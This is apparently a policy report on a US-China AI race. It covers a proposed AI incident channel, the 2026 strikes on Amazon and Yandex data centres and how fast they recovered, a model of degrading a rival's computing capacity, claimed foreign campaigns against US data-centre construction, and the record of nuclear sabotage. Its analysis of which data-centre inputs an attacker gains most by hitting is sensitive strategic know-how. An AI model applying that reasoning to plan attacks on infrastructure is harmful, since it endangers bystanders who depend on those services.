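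The American and Chinese leaders agreed at their Washington summit on 25 September to set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical, except that the American one uses "SI" where the Chinese one uses "AI". Days earlier, Bessent had said notices would concern incidents that threatened national security.

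EconoTimes found that by mid-November, neither government had publicly said who would staff the channel, which incidents they would have to report, or what should happen after a warning. Paul Triolo told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring their own AI companies to report serious incidents. That seems right, since a government can't warn a rival about an intrusion it hasn't heard of. 华尔街见闻's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese commentary that draws on people close to the negotiations, recommends that the two sides define a major risk and agree on reporting deadlines, what information to share, and the consequences of failing to report.

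Progress since then has been modest. Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the countries to exchange methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). On 16 November the United States tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips, and China objected. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later, and Xi called for closer coordination against AI risks (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

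AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports a further understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. But no written statement from the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so neither side could easily hold the other to it. The two governments have confirmed the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper.

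*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* recommends a standing dialogue between the United States and China, modelled partly on the two countries' military talks about encounters at sea. Godek and Elmgren say that such talks last when they are regular, narrow and useful to both sides. A narrow channel could stop an accident from looking like an attack if each side believed the other's warnings. It would do little to reveal a breakthrough, because a laboratory that began an intelligence recursion without an accident might have no incident to report.

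## What attacks on data centres have achieved

Even a government that had judged its rival's progress correctly would need to know how long an attack would delay that rival. Recent wars provide some evidence. In March 2026 Iran damaged Amazon's data centres in the Gulf, and in October Ukraine struck Russian companies' data centres after a long series of Russian strikes on Ukrainian ones. None of these attacks was meant to stop a frontier AI project, so they are much better evidence of what the weapons can do and how fast a company can recover than of how a superpower would react.

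### Iran's strikes on Amazon in the Gulf

In the early hours of 1 March, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) that belong to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and storage. Another drone damaged an AWS site in Bahrain by striking close to it. Iran was retaliating for an American and Israeli attack. Tom's Hardware, in *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers* (2026), couldn't say at the time whether Iran had deliberately targeted Amazon. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, a study from the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories, say that it had.

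AWS reported structural damage, loss of power, and water damage from firefighting. Dozens of its services failed or slowed down, and within days the company told customers to move their work to other parts of the world. The outages also affected some banking operations, according to a Reuters report in The Times of Israel, *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*.

AWS divides each region into "availability zones", clusters of one or more data centres, so that a customer with copies in two zones can survive the loss of either. This protection failed in Bahrain in April, when a second zone went down and took the whole region offline. AWS later said the damage had exceeded what its services "are designed to withstand". Most customers had moved out in the weeks after the first strike, which saved a great deal of data.

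Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports that AWS announced on 15 September that it could not restore anything stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones. It was still working on the other two UAE zones. More than six months after the strikes, AWS had no repair date for either country, but it promised news about the UAE "in the coming months" and about Bahrain in early 2027. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* reports that cruise missiles hit the Bahrain site months after the first strike. The fighting probably slowed the repairs.

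The attack therefore put some of Amazon's buildings out of use for at least half a year, but it disrupted most customers much less because they could continue elsewhere. An AI developer with spare chips in another country could do the same, but if most of its chips were in the damaged buildings, it would lose most of its computing capacity for months.

About a month after the strikes, Iran named Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta and Nvidia among the American companies it considered military targets. It then threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, a planned $30 billion AI data centre. Iran didn't carry out the threat, but in September the UAE was revising its plans for a major AI data centre and considering dispersed, underground and blast-resistant buildings. OpenAI had been expected to take a fifth of a 5-gigawatt complex there, but nobody had signed a lease well over a year after the May 2025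 announcement.

The delay may have other causes, including the ordinary difficulty of financing such a large project. Still, if fear of another attack keeps a gigawatt of AI computing from being built, it will have slowed AI more than the drones did. In October, Iran's security chief warned that data centres and undersea cables would be targets if the fighting resumed, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

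### The exchange between Russia and Ukraine

Russia has systematically attacked Ukrainian data centres since autumn 2025, according to Lupa.cz's Czech report *Ruský Yandex hlásí po útoku ukrajinských dronů na jeho datacentrum výpadky služeb*. Russian targets in the month before Ukraine responded included sites in central Kyiv. President Zelenskyy said Ukraine "responds in mirror-like fashion". Ukraine's main target was Yandex, which runs Russia's leading search engine, taxi and payment services, and a large cloud business.

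| Date (October 2026) | Site | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | Yandex, Sasovo | Stopped completely |
| 9 | Yandex, Kaluga | Several modules disabled |
| 11 | Yandex, Vladimir | Stopped completely |
| 14 | Sberbank, Balakovo | Hit while under construction |
| 18 | VK, Leningrad region | Services stayed available |

The Sasovo data centre stands in the grounds of a machine-tool plant that supplies Russia's defence industry, and The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack* said it was unclear which of the two Ukraine had meant to hit in the first strike. Two more strikes on Yandex within three days left little doubt that Ukraine was targeting the company.

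The attack on Yandex's data centre in Vladimir disrupted more than 80 services, according to Free Press Journal's *Drones Strike Third Yandex Data Centre, Disrupts 80+ Services Across Russia*. The site draws 40 to 50 megawatts and can hold 2,880 server racks. Customers lost access to Yandex's AI models, music and video calls, and failures spread to banking apps and supermarket chains that relied on its cloud. Yandex's taxi drivers took orders by phone and received addresses by text message.

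Yandex recovered much faster than Amazon. It restored its main cloud services on 23 October, 15 days after the first strike, and declared the emergency over from 19 November, according to Kommersant's *«Яндекс» заявил о возвращении к привычному режиму работы облаков* (2026). Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление* (2026) summarises a 2 December broadcast in which Yandex's engineers said they had opened a new cloud zone in 13 days, a job that normally takes months. They also said they had recovered 99.99% of the files in Yandex's consumer storage service, partly by rebuilding racks of drives and piecing damaged files together.

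Business customers lost more. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) reports that 2.84% of the customer data in Yandex Cloud is permanently lost, because the equipment was too badly damaged and the owners had no backups on the platform. Customers who had used Yandex's backup tools lost no data.

Motive probably explains part of the difference between the two companies. Amazon could send its Gulf customers to other regions and had good reason not to rebuild under fire. Yandex's main business was in Russia, where strict rules on keeping data inside the country left it fewer alternatives. A developer racing for AGI would have Yandex's urgency, so Amazon's six months may overstate how long such a developer would be idle.

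### What happened to the supercomputers

The damaged Yandex sites also housed the three supercomputers the company uses to develop its AI models. Chervonenkis and Lyapunov were at Sasovo, and Galushkin was at Vladimir. All three run on Nvidia A100s, American chips that sanctions make very hard for Russia to replace.

Reports conflict about the condition of Yandex's three supercomputers. UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026) summarises an investigation by the outlet T-invariant, which says Yandex's outside-air cooling drew soot into the server racks and caused short circuits. T-invariant estimates that cleaning could take up to six months and replacing ruined chips could take years. But The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026) reports that Yandex said on 26 October that all three machines were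 unharmed and that it had moved them to safer places. Yandex also said they were not yet back online.

Yandex has an incentive to play down the damage, and T-invariant estimated it from outside the company. But by Yandex's own account, the strikes stopped its main AI machines for at least two weeks without breaking them. Vedomosti's summary of the December broadcast covers storage, the cloud, payments and taxis but not the supercomputers, so the delay to Yandex's AI work could be a few weeks or much longer.

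In his Council on Foreign Relations article, Connor Martin expects a "minimal effect" on the global AI race, because one Russian university estimates that Russia is as much as three to five years behind the United States and China.

The exchange is also weak evidence against the hope that mutual vulnerability brings restraint. Each side could reach the other's data centres, and both attacked anyway. But they were already at war, so attacking a data centre added little to the danger they faced, whereas two countries at peace would have far more to lose.

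### Why data centres are easy to hit and hard to replace

Martin names three weaknesses of data centres: they are large, they can't move, and they depend on several systems working together. The average data centre has covered about 100,000 square feet, and Clancy and Naugle estimate that the biggest AI sites have nearly 600,000 square feet of floor space. Yandex did move its supercomputers, but they are tiny by the standards of frontier AI. Moving hundreds of thousands of chips would require another site with hundreds of megawatts of unused power.

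An attacker can shut down a data centre without reaching its chips by damaging the power supply or cooling, as Mint, an Indian newspaper, points out in its summary of Martin's article. The strikes on Vladimir damaged electrical substations and cut power to parts of the city. Crews had restored about 80% of the electricity by the same morning, but the data centre stayed shut. A power cut outside the site may therefore last hours, while burnt equipment inside takes weeks or months to replace.

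Some kinds of computing work are easier to move than others. Stored data can survive anywhere that holds a copy, and some Ukrainian companies kept backups in the European Union. Answering customers' questions can be spread over many sites. Training a frontier model is the hardest to move, because it needs very many chips working closely together. Ordinary data centres can't easily take over this training. Racks of AI chips that draw more than 100 kilowatts need liquid cooling, which older buildings lack, and Clancy and Naugle say most training racks draw at least that much. Racks that only run finished models draw 15 to 30 kilowatts.

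A developer could still protect its research by cutting off customers. Clancy and Naugle report that training recently took nearly 70% of AI data-centre capacity. At that ratio, a developer that lost 30% of its chips could in principle keep training at full strength by using all its remaining chips for training. However, some of the machines that had served customers would be poorly suited to training, and the developer would lose most of its revenue. A state-backed project might accept that loss for a few months more readily than a company would.

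Russia is responding by requiring commercial data-centre operators to hold 10% of their capacity in reserve for essential services, under a decree President Putin signed on 2 November. The UAE is considering building data centres underground, which Hendrycks and colleagues expect to take three to five times as long as ordinary construction. Spare capacity seems the better investment for a developer in a hurry, since it also helps against a fire, a flood or a cyberattack.

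### A model of capacity that rivals can degrade

Clancy and Naugle treat a country's AI capacity as something it can build up and a rival can wear down. They assume that all kinds of AI can be grouped together as "agentic AI", that agentic AI becomes a source of national power, and that countries may use diplomatic, economic or military means to control who has it. They measure national power in AI mainly by total computing speed.

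That total depends on chips, electricity and water, while new AI models also need data and skilled people. Growth creates a shortage of some input, which prompts investment, and new supply arrives after a delay that varies by input. If the supply arrives too late, growth stalls. The model is symmetrical, so each country can add to any of its own inputs and degrade any of its rival's.

An attacker probably gains most by hitting whatever the rival is already short of. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has enough chips for 100 units of computing but enough electricity for only 80. Destroying 15% of the chips would not reduce its computing, because the remaining chips could still handle 85 units. Destroying 15% of the electricity supply would cut its computing from 80 units to 68. A government that judges an attack by the number of chips destroyed could therefore badly misjudge its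 effect.

The model can't be used to estimate how long any of this would delay a rival, because it is a diagram of causes and effects with no simulation yet. Clancy and Naugle call its growth figures "notional and directional". The model also leaves out better algorithms, tampering with training data and compromised chip supplies. The study's most useful numbers describe eleven large AI sites, using data from Epoch AI. The study measures computing power in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work.

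| Site | H100 equivalents | Power (megawatts) | Capital cost ($ billion) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta Prometheus, Ohio | 475,704 | 614 | 19.6 |
| Anthropic-Amazon Project Rainier, Indiana | 471,566 | 751 | 24.0 |
| Microsoft Fairwater, Georgia | 436,569 | 506 | 13.8 |
| xAI Colossus 2, Tennessee | 280,838 | 279 | 8.9 |
| xAI Colossus 1, Tennessee | 275,796 | 498 | 12.9 |
| OpenAI-Oracle Stargate, Texas | 254,674 | 295 | 8.0 |
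| Google New Albany, Ohio | 235,426 | 543 | 17.3 |
| Amazon Canton, Mississippi | 214,348 | 341 | 10.9 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei, Hebei | 168,128 | 474 | 15.1 |
| Google Omaha, Nebraska | 109,880 | 189 | 6.1 |
| Google Pryor, Oklahoma | 62,851 | 195 | 6.2 |

These sites add up to about 3 million H100 equivalents, 4,700 megawatts and $143 billion. The list is incomplete, because eight of Epoch AI's 19 projects lacked some of the figures, and sites under construction have been growing quickly. The sites also depend heavily on cooling. Project Rainier needs about 458,000 litres of water an hour, by Clancy and Naugle's formula.

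Three of the ten American sites hold 49% of their combined computing power, so a few successful strikes could do serious damage. Power use would be a poor guide to a site's computing power, since Colossus 2 gets about 1,000 H100 equivalents from each megawatt and Alibaba's site gets about 350.

### What similar damage would do to a leading developer

The three Yandex supercomputers are tiny by comparison. TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes* lists peak speeds that add up to about 70 petaflops, or 70 quadrillion operations a second. Supercomputer rankings use high-precision arithmetic, at which an H100 performs about 67 trillion operations a second, so the three machines together equal roughly 1,000 H100s. (Clancy and Naugle's figure of 4 petaflops for an H100 applies only to the much less precise arithmetic that AI can use.) xAI's two Colossus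 sites had about 557,000 H100 equivalents between them. A loss the size of all three Yandex machines would have reduced that total by about 0.2%.

Losing a whole site would be much more serious. Each of the two Colossus sites holds about half of their combined computing power, so losing one would set xAI back by about one doubling time. If a developer's capacity doubled every six months, an attacker would have to destroy about 55% of it to set the developer back seven months, which is America's lead over China.

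Even that may overstate the delay, because the victim could rent or requisition other companies' chips. The other nine American sites in the table could replace all of Colossus 2 by giving up 11% of their capacity. Chips spread over nine sites are worse for training than chips in one. Rivals would also be reluctant to help, but a government that believed it was in a race for survival could compel them. Delaying the whole country would therefore take many strikes at once, or repeated strikes as the sites were repaired.

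Iran and Ukraine were also close enough to their targets to attack them with drones. Neither the United States nor China could send cheap drones from its own territory to the other's main sites, and an attack with long-range missiles could look like the start of a nuclear war. Data centres would still be fragile in a race between superpowers, but attacking them would cost more.

### Claims that foreign campaigns slow American construction

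A rival could also try to stop data centres from being built. Clancy and Naugle suggest that information campaigns could amplify local anger about the sites and the power and water projects that serve them. Slower construction would lower a country's growth rate, and such losses compound.

Several companies and officials say this is already happening. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) described a campaign that it named "Data Center Bandwagon". OpenAI said it had banned a cluster of accounts, probably from China, whose operators asked ChatGPT in Chinese to write posts in which they posed as Americans critical of data centres. This is good evidence that somebody tried, but according to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026), the campaign doesn't appear to have worked.

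In August, the social media platform X said it had found about 200,000 accounts in a suspected Chinese bot farm. Around 200 of them (0.1%) had posted about American AI and energy policy. Walker (2026) reported this under the headline *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*, which is much stronger than the evidence. OpenAI and X also have an interest in the question, since OpenAI needs new data centres and Elon Musk controls both X and xAI.

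Kevin O'Leary, the lead investor in a planned 40,000-acre data centre in Utah, claimed to have "irrefutable" evidence that the organisers of protests against it were working for the Chinese government. He later said he had no evidence, and he now faces a defamation suit.

Alethea, a company that tracks online influence, did a more careful analysis. It found Russian, Chinese and Iranian media and some fake accounts spreading criticism of American data centres, and warned that this could stall permits. Richards (2026), in *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*, went through Alethea's examples and found that nearly all translated or reposted work by American journalists and researchers, often for readers outside the United States. Alethea didn't dispute this, and told Richards that its analysis "does not attempt to measure impact" and that suggesting otherwise would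 be dishonest.

Americans have many reasons of their own to oppose data centres, such as higher electricity bills. In a University of Pennsylvania survey from August, 61% opposed new ones in their area, up 12 percentage points from an earlier survey, according to Mint's *Are Chinese bots influencing US citizens?*. A few hundred accounts are very unlikely to have caused a shift that large.

The House Energy and Commerce Committee nevertheless asked the FBI and White House advisers in June for a briefing on foreign campaigns. Its letter cited an estimate that opposition had delayed or obstructed about $45.8 billion of projects in Virginia alone. That is almost a third of the cost of all eleven sites in the table, so a rival would have good reason to encourage the opposition if it could. But the estimate covers opposition campaigns in general and doesn't show that foreign accounts delayed any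 project.

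## What sabotage of nuclear programmes achieved

Nobody has yet attacked a data centre to stop a rival from building advanced AI, but since 1942 states have attacked nuclear programmes to stop rivals from building bombs. Supporters and critics of MAIM both cite these attacks. The important facts about each attack are what the attacker hit, how much time it gained, how the target reacted, and whether the conflict spread.

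A country can make the explosive material for a nuclear bomb by enriching uranium, which means using fast-spinning machines called centrifuges to raise the share of uranium-235, the type bombs need, to about 90%. It can also run a reactor and extract plutonium from the used fuel. Attackers usually target centrifuges and reactors because these, like AI chips, are expensive and slow to replace.

### Stuxnet at Natanz

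Stuxnet, a computer worm that most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges there in late 2009 or early 2010. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, inferred that these machines had broken and that the worm could have been the cause. Iran's centrifuges often broke anyway, but usually in smaller numbers.

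The Pakistani newspaper Dawn puts the loss at 1,000 of 9,000 centrifuges (11%), while the Irish broadcaster RTÉ puts it at 1,000 of 5,000 (20%). The two figures are probably compatible, because Iran had installed many machines that it wasn't running.

Estimates of the delay vary more. The US government thought its sabotage campaign had cost Iran 18 months to two years, an estimate other analysts considered too high. RTÉ calls the effect "devastating". But a 2011 analysis by Albright and his colleagues, quoted in Iran Times, found that Stuxnet had shut down many groups of centrifuges for months without delaying the growth of Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium. Production dipped in 2010 and then recovered. The lower estimates therefore seem more plausible, at least for the production of low-enriched uranium.

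The loss may have hurt Iran more by depleting its limited supply of centrifuge materials. The same analysis estimated that Iran had enough for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges in total. With 9,000 installed, it could have built another 3,000 to 6,000, and replacing 1,000 broken ones used up between a sixth and a third of that reserve.

Stuxnet gained time partly because nobody recognised it as an attack at first, and Iranian engineers blamed poor equipment and design flaws. For the same reason, it couldn't serve as a warning to Iran to stop. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad later admitted only to problems with "a limited number of our centrifuges", according to a report from the Institute for Science and International Security (2010). Iran didn't go to war over Stuxnet. American prosecutors later charged Iranian hackers with attacking US banks between 2011 and 2013, and many analysts saw those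 attacks as partly a reply to Stuxnet.

Iran's response to later sabotage caused more trouble. An explosion at Natanz in April 2021 probably put about 5,000 centrifuges out of action, according to JNS's *Natanz blast likely took 5000 centrifuges offline though its progression is troublesome*. Iran responded by promising to enrich uranium to 60%, and it went on to do so. Enriching uranium from 60% to weapons grade is a short step that needs far fewer centrifuges than starting from a lower level. The explosion was probably not Iran's only reason, because it also wanted leverage in talks about its nuclear programme.

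Sabotage didn't stop Iran from getting closer to a bomb. In January 2011, soon after Stuxnet, the United States estimated that Iran could make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in about a year, according to USIP's *Iran’s Nuclear Setbacks*. By mid-2025, American agencies thought Iran could both make the uranium and build the bomb in three to six months.

### Israel's raid on Osirak

Osirak was a research reactor near Baghdad that France had supplied to Iraq. Iranian jets bombed it in September 1980, days after Iraq invaded Iran, but did little damage. On 7 June 1981 Israeli jets destroyed it. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built several bombs and destroyed Israel.

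In *Revisiting Osirak*, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used new Iraqi sources to challenge the idea that the raid had stopped an Iraqi bomb. She found that the raid had started a secret weapons programme where none had existed. Iraq had to take a slower and more difficult technical route, and the programme was very inefficient, but ten years later Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb. Her Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, adds that Iraq meant to use Osirak to gain know-how rather than to make plutonium for weapons.

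The Duelfer Report, from the American investigation after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, supports the same conclusion. In a passage quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005), it says that the raid on Osirak and the failure to replace the reactor pushed Iraq into secret uranium enrichment by the mid-1980s.

Defenders of Israel's raid on Iraq's reactor note that Iraq never got a bomb. Amos Yadlin, who flew in the raid and later ran Israeli military intelligence, wrote that after Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, both countries' programmes "were never fully resumed". The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* calls this deeply misleading at best, because it leaves out what Iraq did in the 1980s. A better argument for the raid is that it cut Iraq off from its supplier. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann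 and Kreps, 2012) points out that France refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme afterwards.

The two sides disagree about what Saddam would have done if Israel had left the reactor alone. If he would have sought a bomb anyway, the raid gained years by forcing Iraq onto the slower route. If the raid made him decide to build one, it may have gained nothing. Braut-Hegghammer's evidence favours the second view, though it can't show that he would never have started a weapons programme. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed finally ended Iraq's effort, so the outcome can't be credited to the raid alone.

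The conflict hardly spread, probably because Iraq was already fighting Iran. Libya looked for partners to bomb Dimona, Israel's main nuclear site, but neither Iraq nor the Soviet Union was interested. Iraq fired missiles at Dimona ten years later, during the Gulf War, but they missed.

### The strikes on Iran in June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in on 22 June. In 12 days they destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Israel also killed leading nuclear scientists. An early assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at less than six months, according to *Military force may have delayed Iran’s nuclear ambitions*. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why Israel’s security doctrine won’t help it achieve strategic stability* (2025) reported early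 estimates ranging from several months to a few years.

American agencies later estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran by about six months. The Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say* reports that before the strikes the agencies thought Iran needed three to six months to build a bomb, and afterwards nine months to a year. The estimate had not changed by May 2026, after two months of a second war.

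These figures describe how long Iran would take to build a bomb if it rushed, so they can stay the same for years if it doesn't try. The actual interruption has already lasted longer than six months. In October 2026 Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), said the agency had seen no attempt to repair the damaged sites since June 2025, according to NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites*. By that measure, the strikes have worked better than the early estimates suggested.

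But the IAEA can see much less than before. Its inspectors used to visit Iranian facilities almost every day, and Iran hasn't let them back into any of the bombed ones. They can't locate 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Iran told the IAEA on 12 June 2025 about an enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing started. The agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) says that a report in September raised alarm about another site, Pickaxe Mountain.

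Iran's response is discouraging for anyone who hopes that threats of sabotage could lead to inspections of AI projects. Iran was being inspected before the strikes and has since used the attacks as a reason to refuse inspections. In November it argued that it had no duty to accept full monitoring while the United States was threatening to attack (The Business Times, *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*). The United States and three European governments accused it of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

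When the strikes began, the Arms Control Association's *Israeli Strikes Risk Driving Iran Toward Nuclear Weapons* predicted that they would make an Iranian bomb more likely in the long run. As far as anyone can tell, that hasn't happened, but Iran has shut out the inspectors, who are the outsiders best placed to notice.

The conflict did spread after the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. President Trump gave Iran's nuclear programme as a main reason for the attack. Iran struck Amazon's data centres in the Gulf the next day. A truce in April didn't settle the war, and American analysts concluded in July that further strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026). The first campaign seems to have lasted only 12 days because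 both sides chose to stop, and the United States and Israel still feared the missing uranium when it ended.

### Attacks that leaders rejected

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Like Bertrand Russell, Winston Churchill wanted to use this monopoly. In 1948, while in opposition, he argued that the West should press its demands on Moscow before the Soviets had the bomb too. Fuhrmann notes that some influential Americans were still calling for preventive strikes in the 1950s.

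American leaders had practical and moral reasons to refuse preventive war. In 1947 the United States had only about a dozen bombs, while the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe. NSC-68, a secret policy paper of April 1950, argued that a nuclear attack probably wouldn't force Moscow to surrender and that many Americans would find it repugnant. President Truman publicly rejected preventive war that September. American leaders also overestimated how much time they had. Weeks before the first Soviet test, the CIA still considered 1953 the most likely date for it.

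President Kennedy came closer to attacking China's programme. Fuhrmann reports that the options included tactical nuclear weapons and saboteurs from Taiwan. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson trace the decision in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). In July 1963 Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about action against China, but Khrushchev wasn't interested. A State Department study in 1964 argued that a small Chinese arsenal would barely change the military balance. That September, President Johnson's advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked attack. China tested one a month later.

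The decision also spared Washington from relying on poor intelligence. American analysts had expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium. Because they had misjudged which part of the programme was furthest ahead, an attack based on their assessment might have left the most urgent target until last.

Other governments have also decided against attacking. The Soviet Union seriously considered striking Chinese nuclear sites during a border crisis in 1969. Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, then called it off at the last minute. India feared international condemnation, and Fuhrmann thinks such a raid could well have caused a war. In these cases and in China's, the rival got the bomb and the government that had feared this learned to coexist with it. That is some evidence for tolerating a rival's success, though each of these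 governments either had nuclear weapons of its own or could build them.

### Comparing the attacks

Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011), in *Attacking the Atom*, compared 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. They found that peacetime attacks caused modest delays. Attacks during wars achieved less, because the attackers often missed or didn't know where the important sites were. Fuhrmann's account of the record includes these:

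| Attack | Effect on the programme |
| --- | --- |
| Allies on a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway, 1942–44 | The first raid failed; bombing in 1943 set production back a few months; saboteurs sank a ferry carrying the remaining supplies in 1944 |
| Iraq on Iran's unfinished Bushehr power plant, 1984 onwards | Varying damage over several raids |
| United States on Iraqi sites, 1991 | Heavy damage to some; many bombs missed, and unknown sites escaped |
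| United States on an Iraqi enrichment plant, 1993 | Significantly curtailed one method of enrichment |
| Israel on Syria's al-Kibar reactor, 2007 | Heavy damage; Syria bulldozed the remains |

The finding about peacetime attacks rests on very little evidence. In their 2012 article, Fuhrmann and Kreps count only two such attacks since 1941, on Osirak and al-Kibar. Iraq and Syria each had their main facility at a single site, and Braut-Hegghammer disputes that the Osirak attack succeeded.

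Kreps and Fuhrmann also found that attacks worked best when a country was still far from a bomb, which is when international law gives the attacker the least justification. A saboteur would face the same dilemma in AI if growth were superexponential.

Braut-Hegghammer expects the target's reaction to depend on how advanced its programme is. A beginner may decide that rebuilding is too expensive. A country that has mastered the technology can rebuild quickly, has powerful domestic supporters of the programme, and may speed up. American and Chinese AI are both far past the beginner's stage, so by her reasoning an attack would be more likely to make either country try harder.

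An earlier study, *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, found that fear of retaliation or condemnation did little to explain which programmes states attacked. Their choices depended more on how dangerous they thought the other country would be with a bomb. That sense of danger usually comes partly from a history of violent conflict. In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps, who wrote the study, thought an attack on Iran less likely than the news suggested, partly because Israel and Iran had never fought a direct war. The two countries exchanged missile strikes in 2024, and Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the following year, which fits the theory fairly well. American and Chinese troops last fought each other in the Korean War.

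### Where the comparison with AI holds

Fuhrmann and Kreps also explained in 2012 why Iran would be harder to set back than Iraq had been, and their reasons can be applied to AI.

| What helps an attacker | Iraq, 1981 | Iran, 2025 | American AI | Chinese AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One vital site | Yes | No, at least three | No, though a few sites hold much of the computing power | No, and some of it is abroad |
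| Known locations | Yes | Not all | Mostly, for large sites | Mostly, except for rented or smuggled chips |
| Dependence on foreign suppliers | High | Low | High, for chips made in Taiwan | High, for the best chips |

AI resembles Iran's nuclear programme on the first condition. The largest of the ten American sites listed earlier holds about 17% of their combined computing power. If capacity doubles every six months, replacing it would take about seven weeks. AI is more like Iraq's programme on the third condition. France's refusal to help may have delayed Iraq more than the loss of one reactor did, and a country that lost its chip supply couldn't easily rebuild its data centres. But denying a country chips doesn't require an attack, and the United States already withholds its best ones from China.

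In June 2025 the attackers destroyed Iran's equipment, but the uranium it had enriched apparently survived. Copies of a model would probably survive a strike on a data centre too. US officials have considered sending troops to seize the uranium, and if they succeeded, Iran would have to spend years enriching more. Nobody could seize every copy of a model, because it can be stored in many places at once.

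Uranium stored in a tunnel keeps its value, whereas a leading AI model is soon out of date. A six-month delay is short for a nuclear programme that has run for decades, but it would use up most of America's seven-month lead in AI. The nuclear record can therefore understate how useful sabotage would be in an AI race. It can also make the success of sabotage look easier to judge than it would be in that race. Israel only needed to keep Iran from getting a bomb, but an AI saboteur has to slow its rival by more than the attack and any retaliation slow its own work.

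Bombing an enrichment plant also disrupts little besides a nuclear programme. A commercial data centre may be handling bank payments as well as training a model, so an attack on it would harm more bystanders and be harder to justify. The attack might also be mistaken for one on the economy as a whole.

Being close to a breakthrough can attract an attack. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability? (2026)* finds that Iran had treated its nearness to a bomb as leverage, but that from 2024 this nearness became a weakness Iran had to protect. An AI company that boasts of being months from superintelligence could expose its country to the same risk of attack, even if the boast is meant only for investors.

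The biggest difference from an AI race between the United States and China is that Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when Israel and the United States bombed them. In Fuhrmann's survey, the only attack on the nuclear sites of a country that already had the bomb is Iraq's failed missile attack on Dimona, during a war. The closest precedent for an American or Chinese strike on the other's data centres is from 1969, when Moscow considered striking China's nuclear sites, five years after China's first test, and decided against it.

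## Sabotage and obstruction between companies

Governments carried out the attacks on nuclear programmes, but private companies build most frontier AI. A company that wants to win can improve its own models or damage its competitors' work. Since the 1980s, economists have studied when damage is the better choice.

### Why contests reward harm

The labour economist Edward Lazear described the problem in 1989. If a firm promotes whoever does best, an employee can get ahead by working harder or by spoiling a colleague's work, because only the ranking counts. Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015), in *Sabotage in Contests*, a survey of the research that followed, write what a contestant can expect as

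w + p × Δw − c

Here w is what a loser gets, Δw is how much more the winner gets, p is the contestant's chance of winning and c is what the contestant spends. Honest effort and sabotage both raise p, and both add to c. Contestants therefore sabotage more when winning is worth much more than losing, and less when sabotage is difficult or likely to bring punishment.

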